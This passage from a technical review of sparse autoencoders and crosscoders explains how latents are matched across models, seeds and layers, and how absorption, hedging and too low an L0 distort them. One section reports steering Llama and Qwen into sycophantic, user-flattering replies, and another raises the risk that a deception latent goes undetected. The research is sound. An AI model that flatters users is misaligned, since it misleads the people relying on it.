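| Universal autoencoder | 0.760 | – | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

A researcher who ran only the joint test would have ranked SPARC first. Under separate selection, its median correlation is zero because most of the latents counted are rare and do not correlate, but a core of about 7,600 latents still has correlations of around 0.75. For both SPARC and the universal autoencoder, the correlations also come from shorter training runs than the explained-variance figures.

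SharedSAE keeps most of its agreement across models when latents are selected separately for each model. On a typical token, 59 of the 128 latents selected for each model were common to all four, compared with about 3 expected by chance. These shared latents alone explained 72.5% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for all 128.

Separate selection removes the influence of the joint choice at test time, but the encoders were still trained to agree. Without the requirement to reconstruct one model from another, the median correlation in the smaller experiment fell from 0.87 to 0.70, so the training objective creates some of the agreement.

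Joint training cannot create all of this agreement, however. Each encoder receives only its own model's activations, so it can reproduce a latent from another model only if its own model contains the necessary information in a form that a simple encoder can extract. The same reasoning applies to models added later. Ognev and colleagues froze a dictionary trained on three models and trained only a new encoder and decoder for a fourth. When latents were selected using only the added model's activations, the added models reached about 97% to 98% of the explained variance of their dedicated autoencoders. Their latents also correlated with those of the original models as strongly as after joint training. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks replace standard attention with a different mechanism.

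The best interpretation is that these models have enough in common to support one dictionary, but that many other dictionaries would fit each model about equally well. That would explain why joint training finds a decomposition that suits all four, while separate training produces decompositions that correlate at only 0.43. The geometry also matches less closely than the firing patterns do. For the latents that all four models use, the decoder directions scored 0.31 on RSA and 0.34 on SVCCA, compared with 0.00 and 0.17 for shuffled pairings.

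The evidence is weakest for rare latents. Of the 32,768 latents, 10,776 were active on at least one token in a thousand in all four models, but 19,190 fell below that rate in every model. The tests also cover only small models, English text and, for the main results, one depth in each network.

### When shared latents look specific to one model

Researchers also use crosscoders to look for differences between models, which is called model diffing. They often compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with the chat model produced by training it further. A latent that appears to exist only in the chat model may be something chat training added. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that many such latents are also in the base model.

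They trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and classified each latent by the lengths of its two decoder directions:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent whose directions in the base and chat models are equally long has Δ = 0.5, and one with no direction in the base model has Δ = 1. Minder and colleagues called latents with Δ above 0.9 chat-only. The original crosscoder's L1 penalty on each latent is the latent's activation times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can falsely make a latent look chat-only in two ways.

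Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes with strength 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.2 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 0.4. The penalty reduces each contribution by λ/2, as in the earlier calculation for ordinary autoencoders, so the chat contribution falls to 0.8 and the base contribution to 0. The latent then has Δ = 1, although the concept is in both models and chat training only made it stronger.

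The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the same concept with different latents for the base and chat models. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in both models. One shared latent with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the loss. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that always fire together also add 1 + 1 = 2. Because the loss is the same either way, training may split one shared concept into two latents that each appear specific to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with identical directions in the two models.

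Their diagnostic, latent scaling, tests whether a supposedly chat-only latent helps to explain the base model. It finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits the base activations, by minimizing

Σ ‖β zⱼ dⱼ − x_base‖²

over many inputs, where zⱼ is the latent's activation and dⱼ its chat direction. Dividing by the corresponding β for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a latent that is truly specific to chat and near 1 for a shared one. To identify the cause, they fit the latent separately to the two parts of the base activation. If the latent helps to explain the reconstruction error, shrinkage has removed it from the base model. If it helps to explain the reconstruction, other latents are already representing it there.

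By this test, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which fixes the number of active latents per batch at an average of k per input. BatchTopK does not penalize the length of a direction, so it does not push small contributions to zero. A duplicated concept also takes up two of the active places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. Most chat-only latents in the new crosscoder passed the test. One responded to false statements by the user. Another responded to personal questions addressed to the model, and fired far more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?"

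Minder and colleagues also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added the latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the half with the higher Δ closed 50% of the gap over the early tokens of a reply, and the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than the rest. Over full replies, however, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders did not reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part they captured.

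A crosscoder with the right latents can still fail to show a change in how a model uses them. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* that each latent has a single activation for all models, so the activation doesn't show which model makes the latent fire. They studied a training method in which a small "student" model writes out its reasoning and a "teacher" model scores every token. Their crosscoder had separate inputs for the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. To examine one version of the student, they put its activations into both student inputs and left the teacher's unchanged.

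On 3 million tokens, every latent that fired at least ten times in one version of the student also fired in the other, and more than 98% of frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than a fifth. One exception was a latent for the word "Wait", which fired 35% less often after training with one of the three teachers. It fired 34% less often in that teacher than in the original student. A comparison of decoder lengths would show no difference between the two versions of the student, although one has moved towards the teacher's way of reasoning.

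### When specific latents look shared

When two models were trained separately, a crosscoder is more likely to make the opposite error and represent a feature specific to one model as shared. It has to reconstruct both models' activations with a limited number of active latents, and a latent that helps reconstruct both reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared a small dense language model, in which every token passes through the whole network, with a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models were nearly at right angles. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the standard objective overestimates sharing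 when the models' activations differ substantially.

Near-zero cosines between latents from separately trained models are weak evidence against shared features. The models have no common coordinate system, so we would expect near-zero cosines even if their features were perfectly shared. The proposed fix requires some latents to have the same direction in both models. This guarantees a high cosine for those latents but does not show that they represent the same thing.

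Jiralerspong and Bricken provide better evidence, because they also tested crosscoders on artificial data where they knew which concepts each model had. The data contained 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of two artificial models. Every design they tried learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Their own design, the dedicated feature crosscoder, reserves some latents for each model and keeps them out of the other model's reconstruction. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts.

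The difference also appeared in a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. In the standard crosscoder, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had on average 11% of their combined decoder length in Qwen. Both designs found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but the standard crosscoder's was less exclusive to Qwen. The dedicated design also found narrower latents for topics such as the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism.

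The dedicated design can exaggerate the differences between models, because the researcher decides in advance how many latents to reserve for each model and training fills those places even if the models differ less than that. On the artificial data, it usually produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it assigned to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents it found for real models did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed. Although the broad Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs with the largest reserved share, the American exceptionalism latent appeared in only two. In preliminary tests, the design also performed poorly on base and fine-tuned models.

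The number of shared and exclusive latents found therefore depends partly on the crosscoder's design. Even a correctly identified exclusive latent shows only that one model has a direction with no linear counterpart in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that Llama may still represent alignment with the Communist Party in some other form.

### Carrying a label or a steering vector to another model

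Labels can transfer well between models when the latents come from a jointly trained dictionary. One rare SharedSAE latent fires on the word "free", about 50 times in 100,000 tokens. Its 15 strongest activations occur at the same text positions in all four models, so a label written for one model is correct for the others.

Ognev and colleagues tested this more systematically by having a language model describe 100 latents and scoring the descriptions separately on each model. Clarity measures whether a description is specific and unambiguous, and purity measures whether it picks out that latent's activations rather than unrelated ones. Only about 17% of the shared descriptions reached a clarity of 0.9 in at least one model. Across all four models, those descriptions averaged 0.85 for clarity and 0.40 for purity. Purity was only 0.46 even in the models where a description had passed the clarity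 threshold, so little was lost in the transfer. Most latents had no clear label to transfer, which is the larger problem. Dedicated autoencoders did no better, with 4% to 10% of descriptions reaching the threshold.

Descriptions of the same latent, written separately for each model, sometimes differed. One latent was labelled "marijuana or drug" in two models and "food or drug-related terms" in another. A second was labelled as fragments of capitalised words in three models and as "class or gourmet" in Llama. Such differences could come from the models or from the examples given to the labelling model.

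A label is reasonably safe to reuse in a new model if the latent fires on the same text when that model alone determines which latents fire, and if the label also passes a test on new text there. For separately trained autoencoders, a highly correlated latent is a good candidate for reusing a label, but the many weakly matched latents need new labels. Fine-tuned models are easier because they start with their base model's features, although a latent that keeps its meaning may fire more or less often.

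Steering vectors need more caution because two models can detect the same concept but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled SharedSAE latent for its effect on the output, and these scores correlated at only 0.48 between models. Steering with the same latent pushed all four models towards the same concept, but latents that detect single tokens didn't work for steering in any of them.

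Some vectors can even transfer without having a latent of their own. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, meaning that it flatters and agrees with the user. No latent in their crosscoder had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with it. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were closest to the vector, then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, using the Llama cosines as weights. If v is the Llama vector, aᵢ a latent's direction in Llama and qᵢ its direction in Qwen, the translated vector is proportional to

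Σ cos(v, aᵢ) qᵢ

Adding this vector to Qwen's activations produced sycophantic replies much like Llama's. The result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is mainly a comparison of sample replies.

Other directions did not transfer. Raising the American exceptionalism latent strongly affected Llama's answers to 30 test prompts, but the corresponding intervention in Qwen did not change the ratings. Because transfer depends on the direction, researchers should treat a steering vector from another model as a candidate until it has been tested in the new model for both the intended effect and changes to unrelated behaviour.

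## Does a feature stay the same from layer to layer?

Within one model, a feature often stays recognisable for several layers, but it can change or disappear before the last layer. Layers are easier to compare than separate models because they share a residual stream. If a layer adds u to the residual stream vector x, the projection onto a latent's direction d goes from d·x to d·x + d·u, so it changes only if u has a component along d.

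Layers can cancel a feature this way or combine it with others. Even a feature that no layer changes can shrink relative to the whole activation vector, because activation vectors grow longer from layer to layer, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) confirmed in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Suppose a feature has strength 3 in a vector of length 30, and the vector later grows to length 120. The feature's share of the squared length falls from 1% to 0.06%. A TopK autoencoder may then drop the feature because other latents are stronger, even though its direction stays the same.

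Two latents can also share a direction and a firing pattern but differ in their causal role. At an early layer, a direction for London can help later layers retrieve facts about the city. After the last layer, the same direction can only make some next tokens more likely, because there are no later layers to use it.

### Matching by firing pattern

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2, using 10 million tokens of text and 12 autoencoders with 24,576 latents each. They counted a latent as passed through if its activations correlated at 0.95 or higher with those of some latent in the next layer, a threshold they chose by reading pairs of descriptions and judging when the two seemed equivalent. More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the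 later layers.

Balcells and colleagues tested whether a latent can seem to disappear because the next layer's autoencoder failed to learn it. They took the part of the next layer's activations that its autoencoder did not reconstruct, measured it along the missing latent's direction, and found no sign of the feature. The feature may instead have split or merged, so that several latents in the next dictionary carry its content.

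Some new latents looked like combinations of earlier ones. A latent for Estonia in layer 2 fired almost only when two latents in layer 1 were both active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Other latents became narrower. One in layer 2 responded to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent in layer 4 responded mainly to evidence in court. A researcher who gave the second latent the same label as the first would wrongly expect it to fire on scientific evidence.

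Small changes can also accumulate. Balcells and colleagues followed a latent for "panic" from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.97, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 between neighbouring layers. Each correlation is the cosine of an angle, here about 14, 8, 8, 8 and 11 degrees. These angles could add up to about 50 degrees, so the correlation between layers 0 and 5 could be as low as about 0.64. It may be much higher, but only a direct comparison of the two layers can establish it.

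The labels of the six "panic" latents vary more than their firing patterns do. GPT-3.5, which wrote the labels, described one latent as "instances of the word 'panic'" and another as words about urgency or crisis. It also labeled a latent "padding or cushioning" when the latent actually responded to "pad" and "pads". A latent in the next layer had a correlation of 0.99 with that one but a quite different label. Comparing the labels of closely matched latents is therefore an easy way to find bad labels.

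When Balcells and colleagues set a latent to zero, the latents in the next layer that were more strongly correlated with it tended to change more, but correlation only weakly predicted the size of the change. This test can miss causal influence, because a second latent may be enough to keep the next-layer latent active.

### Matching by weights

Researchers can also match latents without running any text through the model. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) did this with Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. It searched for the one-to-one pairing of latents in two layers that minimises the squared differences between the autoencoders' weights.

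Before matching, they "fold" each latent's threshold θ into its weights, which improved the matches. They divide the encoder weights and offset by θ, multiply the decoder direction by θ, and set the threshold to 1. If θ is 2, the encoder's reading is 6 and the decoder direction is d, the original latent contributes 6d. After folding, the reading is 3 and the decoder direction is 2d, so the contribution is still 6d. Ordinary decoder directions all have length one, but the folded weights reflect the typical scale of the activations, which grows with depth.

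Balagansky and colleagues then had a language model compare the descriptions of matched latents. It judged that almost none had the same meaning in the first layers of Gemma 2 2B, but more did after layer 10. Similarity then declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

The poor results in early layers may be partly due to the autoencoders. Their average number of active latents falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4, while most later layers have between 70 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose autoencoders with more even sparsity across layers, matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better. A drop in matches between two layers can therefore reflect a difference in sparsity rather than a change in the model.

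They also tested the matches by skipping a layer: they encoded the activations entering it, moved each latent's activation to its match in the next dictionary, and used the decoded result in place of the layer's output. Beyond layer 10, this reduced the model's accuracy only slightly. However, reconstructing the earlier activations and passing them on without matching worked at least as well. The test shows that the matched directions are similar enough to replace each other, but much of its success comes from how little one layer changes the activations.

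### The shared seed

Paulo and Belrose raised a more serious doubt about these matches. They learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which made Gemma Scope, that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same random seed. They concluded that the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues probably depend on that shared seed.

If the autoencoders for layers 12 and 13 share a random seed, latent 500 can start with the same direction in both. The activations at the two layers are similar, so training changes both copies in similar ways. When several decompositions fit about equally well, the two autoencoders may therefore converge to the same one. Their latents would match, even though autoencoders trained from different seeds might learn different latents, as they often do within a single layer.

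Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this explanation. If each latent had stayed close to its starting point, latents with the same number in adjacent layers would match. Balagansky and colleagues tried that pairing as a baseline, and it fitted poorly. But this result is an average over all latents, so some pairs could still match because they had a common starting point. Anyone with the published weights could count how many matched pairs have the same number, which should happen by chance in about one pair in 16,384. A low count would be evidence against a common starting point only if the makers did not reorder the latents before release.

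A proper control would train several autoencoders at each of two adjacent layers. All of them would have the same data, dictionary size and sparsity, and each random seed would be used once at each layer. The percentages below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Comparison | Seeds | Latents with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Same layer | Different | 70% |
| Adjacent layers | Same | 65% |
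| Adjacent layers | Different | 50% |

In this example, the shared seed inflates the matches between layers by 15 percentage points. If the second and third rows were equal, the shared seed would have no effect on the matches. The remaining 50% should be compared with 70% rather than 100%, because even autoencoders trained on the same layer agree on only 70%.

The control would be more informative if researchers first measured how often each latent reappears across runs within its own layer, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with 96 seeds. If a latent reappears in nearly every run at layer 7 but has no match in any run at layer 8, the change of layer is the likely reason. A missing match is only weak evidence of a difference between layers if the latent seldom reappears even at layer 7.

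A comparison across layers should also test the features' causal role. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output alongside how many have similar directions. It studied different seeds rather than different layers, in the image model DINOv2. The share of matched pairs with similar effects on the output rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

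### Following a particle-physics latent

Matching features across successive pairs of adjacent layers gives a path through the network. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, call the result a flow graph. They start with a latent in the residual stream and find the closest decoder direction in each of the previous layer's residual stream, the current layer's MLP output and the current layer's attention output (attention moves information between tokens). If only the previous residual stream has a close match, the feature probably passed through unchanged. If only the MLP or attention output has one, that component probably created it. If both do, the layer probably modified an existing feature.

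One of their graphs for Gemma 2 2B traces latent 14548 in layer 24 back to layer 0. The table gives part of the path, with shortened labels.

| Layer | Latent | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | Neglect or care in family relationships |
| 4 | 11935 | Particle physics and interactions |
| 6 | 2452 | Dark matter detection and experiments |
| 7 | 16335 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | 7614 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
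| 16 | 10649 | Particle physics experiments |
| 17 | 8130 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 24 | 14548 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |

The feature changes along this path. The latent at layer 7 has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with its predecessor at layer 6, but 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and classification. At layer 17, the similarities are 0.48 with the previous residual stream and 0.79 with an MLP latent for theoretical physics. Laptev and colleagues interpret both as places where the MLP added something to an existing feature. In one of their steering experiments, they cut a path wherever its similarity to the previous residual stream fell below 0.5, which would break this path at both layers.

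An analyst who labelled the latent at layer 6 and used the same label for later layers would therefore describe a latent about particle measurements as one about dark matter. Applying the final label to layer 0 would be worse, because the latent there seems to be about families and may be only the closest available match rather than a real predecessor.

Counting the latents separately would be a different mistake. The ten latents on the path from layer 7 to layer 16 have similar labels and strong links between neighbours, so they are better evidence for one persistent feature than for ten. If all ten fire on one sentence, they are not ten independent signs that the sentence is about physics.

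Such copies could greatly inflate a count of the features in a whole model. The GPT-2 dictionaries have 294,912 latents. If 40% of the latents in every layer after the first were copies from the layer before, only about 187,000 would be distinct. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that training a separate autoencoder for each layer often produces redundant features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a crosscoder trained on several layers can replace each set of duplicates with one latent.

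### Do the links in a flow graph affect the model?

Laptev and colleagues tested the links by removing a predecessor's contribution from the activations and checking whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match switched it off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. But when a latent had several active predecessors, it usually switched off only after they removed all of them. For Gemma, the most common result was that none of a latent's matched predecessors was active, so the graphs leave out much of what makes latents fire. The shared seed also affects the Gemma Scope matches in these graphs. The general pattern was similar for Llama 3.1 8B, which they tested with a separate collection of autoencoders.

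Laptev and colleagues then used flow graphs for steering. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten latents, added related ones from other layers, and had the model continue a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. A language model rated how scientific and how coherent each continuation was. Reducing latents across many layers worked better than reducing only the original ten, and the results depended less on the chosen strength. They suggest that many small changes disturb the activations less than one large change.

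Promoting a topic by steering at several layers made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent. The suppression result comes from a single prompt, and intervening on more latents might improve suppression even if they were poorly chosen from the graph. Steering an equal number of unrelated latents would test this.

### One autoencoder for every layer

Lawson and colleagues avoided matching by training a single TopK autoencoder on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate training example. Each latent has the same direction and encoder weights at every layer, so a researcher can check which layers it fires at. The doubt about shared seeds doesn't arise because there is only one autoencoder.

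They expected a latent to become active at some layer and stay active. Over 10 million tokens, most latents did fire at several layers, but on any one token a latent was usually active at only one. They measured this by treating each latent's activations as a distribution over layers and computing the variance. For example, a latent that fires only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another has a variance of 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. If it stayed equally active from layer 3 to layer 9 on both tokens, the variance would be 4 for each token and for the two together.

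In the models studied, a latent's variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance across tokens. The same direction can therefore be useful at many depths without staying active as one token moves through the network. This also limits what similar labels in different layers can show, because two latents can fit the same description but fire on different tokens.

The same feature might have different directions at different layers, so a latent with one fixed direction could miss it at some of them. Lawson and colleagues tested this with the tuned lens, a set of learned maps that translate each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's. Latent activity on single tokens then spread over more layers, but the overall pattern remained. Part of the pattern may arise because the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer, which can exclude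 a feature that is still present in the residual stream.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains the latents at each layer to predict the latents at the next, working backwards from the model's output. This should make it easier to trace how information reaches the output. But some of the agreement between layers may come from the training objective, as with dictionaries trained jointly on several models.

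## What goes wrong when concepts are correlated, nested or multidimensional?

A latent can recur across seeds, models and layers and still be misleading. The risk is greatest when a concept often occurs with another, is a special case of another, or takes more than one direction to represent. Someone who interprets latents one at a time may then conclude that a model lacks a concept it has, count one concept as many, or give two concepts the same label.

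### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Suppose a model represents pets with direction p and dogs with direction c. The directions are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Every dog is a pet, so a text about a cat gives the vector p, a text about a dog gives p + c, and no text gives c alone. Two different dictionaries can reconstruct these vectors exactly.

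| | Latents along p and c | Latents along p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents, cat text | 1 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, cat text | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents, dog text | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty, dog text | 2 | 1.41 |

If 25% of texts mention a pet and 5% mention a dog, the average L1 penalty is 0.30 with separate latents and 0.27 with the merged one. Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, so the penalty favours the merged latent, as in Dorrell's analysis of nested features.

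The pet latent then has to stay off when the text is about a dog. An encoder can do this by reading along p − c instead of p, because (p − c)·p = 1 and (p − c)·(p + c) = 0. The decoder direction is still p, so comparing decoder directions would match the latent perfectly to the pet concept, even though it fires only on pets other than dogs, a problem called feature absorption.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced feature absorption with four artificial features, one active on 25% of inputs and three on 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one of the rare features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present, and the rare feature's latent absorbed the common feature's direction. The other two features were unaffected.

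"A is for Absorption" looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using first letters, because anyone can check the right answer for every token. The model was given examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. For each letter, the study compared a probe, a linear classifier trained on labelled activations, with the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. None of the autoencoders matched the probes. In dictionaries with a low L0, the letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

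Latent 6510 at layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines how often a latent is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can correctly output that word's first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to various spellings of "short", fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

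Setting latent 1085, the "short" latent, to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the latent before zeroing it, zeroing had little effect. The latent therefore contained the information about the first letter.

A researcher who saw that latent 6510 did not activate on "short" could wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the S. The same mistake would matter more if a deception latent did not activate on one kind of deception because a narrower latent had absorbed it. The narrower latent is misleading too, because a label such as "short" omits the letter information in the latent's direction.

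Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if the probe recognised the letter, all of the letter's main latents were inactive, and a single other latent clearly had the largest effect on the answer. This misses cases in which several latents absorb the letter together or the main latent fires weakly, so the true rate is probably higher. The test also stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. Even so, they found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a hierarchical design, uses the same test and requires an F1 score above 0.4 to treat a latent as representing a letter.

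Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and when fewer latents were active (lower L0). But general first-letter latents returned in Peng and colleagues' largest dictionaries, which seems to conflict with the effect of size. Those dictionaries also allowed more active latents, so excessive sparsity may be a larger cause of absorption than dictionary size.

Ordinary feature splitting is easier to deal with than absorption. One Gemma Scope dictionary has a latent for words beginning with "L" and another for words beginning with "l". A researcher could count one concept as two, but both latents are easy to find and together they cover the letter. With absorption, the general latent has exceptions that a researcher would not expect from its label.

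### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traces to the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has no latent for a feature, mixing part of that feature into the latent of a correlated one can lower the error.

In one case they analyse, the dictionary has a single latent. Suppose 30% of texts mention a pet other than a dog, 10% mention a dog, and the rest mention no pet. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction and have no offsets, the latent reconstructs the part of each vector that lies along that direction. The table compares the pure pet direction with the one that minimises the average error.

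| Latent direction | Error, other pets | Error, dogs | Average over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96p + 0.29c | 0.084 | 0.445 | 0.070 |

Tilting the latent's direction about 17 degrees towards "dog" makes reconstruction slightly worse for other pets but much better for dogs, so the average error falls by 30%. The dictionary with the lower error therefore has a latent that matches neither feature. Raising the L1 penalty does not help, because the tilted latent fires on the same texts as the untilted one.

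Unlike absorption, which requires nested features, hedging requires only correlation. When an autoencoder had a single latent for two positively correlated features, the latent gained some of the second feature's direction unless the L1 penalty was high. When the features were negatively correlated, the latent gained a negative component of that direction, and raising the penalty made no difference. With one latent for each feature, the autoencoder recovered both features correctly in either case.

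Real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, so Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be normal. To measure it, they trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, then continued training each one both with 64 new latents and without them. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose the content that the new latents represent. The old directions moved along the new ones more than along random directions. This effect was strongest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present at 65,536.

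The decrease with dictionary size is stronger evidence than a nonzero value alone, because random directions may be too low a baseline for judging that value.

In one example, a single latent was added and came to respond to the style sheets in web pages (CSS). The existing latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet but can introduce other links too. Before the change, labelling that latent "rel attribute" would have put two concepts under one label. The latent's strongest examples might not reveal the error, since many of them also involve style sheets.

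### Why better reconstruction can mean worse latents

Even a large enough dictionary can mix features if L0, the number of latents active at once, is too low. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and prefer the autoencoder that reconstructs best at a given L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this practice can select the wrong dictionary.

One experiment used five artificial features, two of them active on an average input. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the others, which were otherwise unrelated. At an L0 of 2, the autoencoder found all five. When L0 was lowered to 1.8 and training started from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features moved away from that solution and took on some of the first feature's direction. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative component of that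 direction instead.

In a larger simulation with 50 features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions had an error of 4.88. The true dictionary has to leave out about six of the active features. A dictionary of mixtures can capture part of their contribution, because correlated features are more likely to be active together. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained latents barely resembled the true features, yet explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary.

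Negative mixtures may be especially common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". The label "French poetry" would be accurate for the latent's strongest examples, but turning the latent up would also suppress Harry Potter.

Too high an L0 also causes mixing, although in the simulation many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at 5. To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the dot product of every decoder direction with many activation vectors and sort the results. Most latents should be unrelated to any given input, so a value around the middle of the list should be close to zero. If latents contain pieces of many features, that value will be higher. In the simulation, it was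 lowest at the true L0 of 11.

On Gemma 2 2B, the score rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Autoencoders with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, which test how well a few latents can detect known properties of a text. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

An L0 of 200 may not work best in general. In the earlier first-letter experiments, letter latents in Gemma Scope worked best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though those experiments covered only one kind of concept and used a different autoencoder design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found signs that at an L0 of 750 some latents became cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits every latent. Gerasimov and colleagues found that raising L0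 can also make TopK latents less reproducible across seeds.

### Concepts that form circles and curves

Unlike the concepts discussed so far, "month" has no single direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues described a circle of months and another for the days of the week. A circle lies in a plane, so a model needs two dimensions to represent it.

The number of latents a sparse autoencoder needs to represent a circle depends on how many can be active at once. If two can be active, the three directions in a plane from the earlier example are enough. If only one can be active, each latent covers a small arc, and it takes 32 latents to keep the error below 10% of the circle's radius and 315 to keep it below 1%.

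Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result. If a concept fills d dimensions and at most k latents can be active for it, with k smaller than d, the number of latents needed for an error of ε is at least proportional to

(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where t is the length of the concept's vectors. For a three-dimensional concept with one active latent, ten times the accuracy requires at least about a hundred times as many latents.

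An L1 penalty can favour extra latents even when a few would be enough. With two latents at right angles, a unit vector halfway between them needs an activation of 0.71 from each, for a total penalty of 1.41. A third latent pointing in that direction needs an activation of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, for vectors spread evenly in all directions of the concept's subspace, adding another latent always lowers the best achievable loss as long as the penalty is not too large. The proof does not cover TopK, but they found a similar effect in TopK autoencoders trained on artificial data. When they cut L0 from 64 to 32, the number of latents that carried 90% of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to 647.

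Readers can mistake one multidimensional concept for many separate ones. In an existing autoencoder for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 latents that responded to the names of months. The 12 most important contributed only 28% of the total activation. A catalogue with one entry for each latent would list dozens of month features without showing the circle that connects them.

### What each design assumes about concepts

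*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of σ, the function that sets most latents to zero, also restricts which inputs a latent can single out. Each SAE design therefore works best for concepts with a particular shape.

| Design | Where a latent can fire | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
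| TopK | In wedges where it outranks its competitors | Concepts lie at different angles and have the same number of dimensions |

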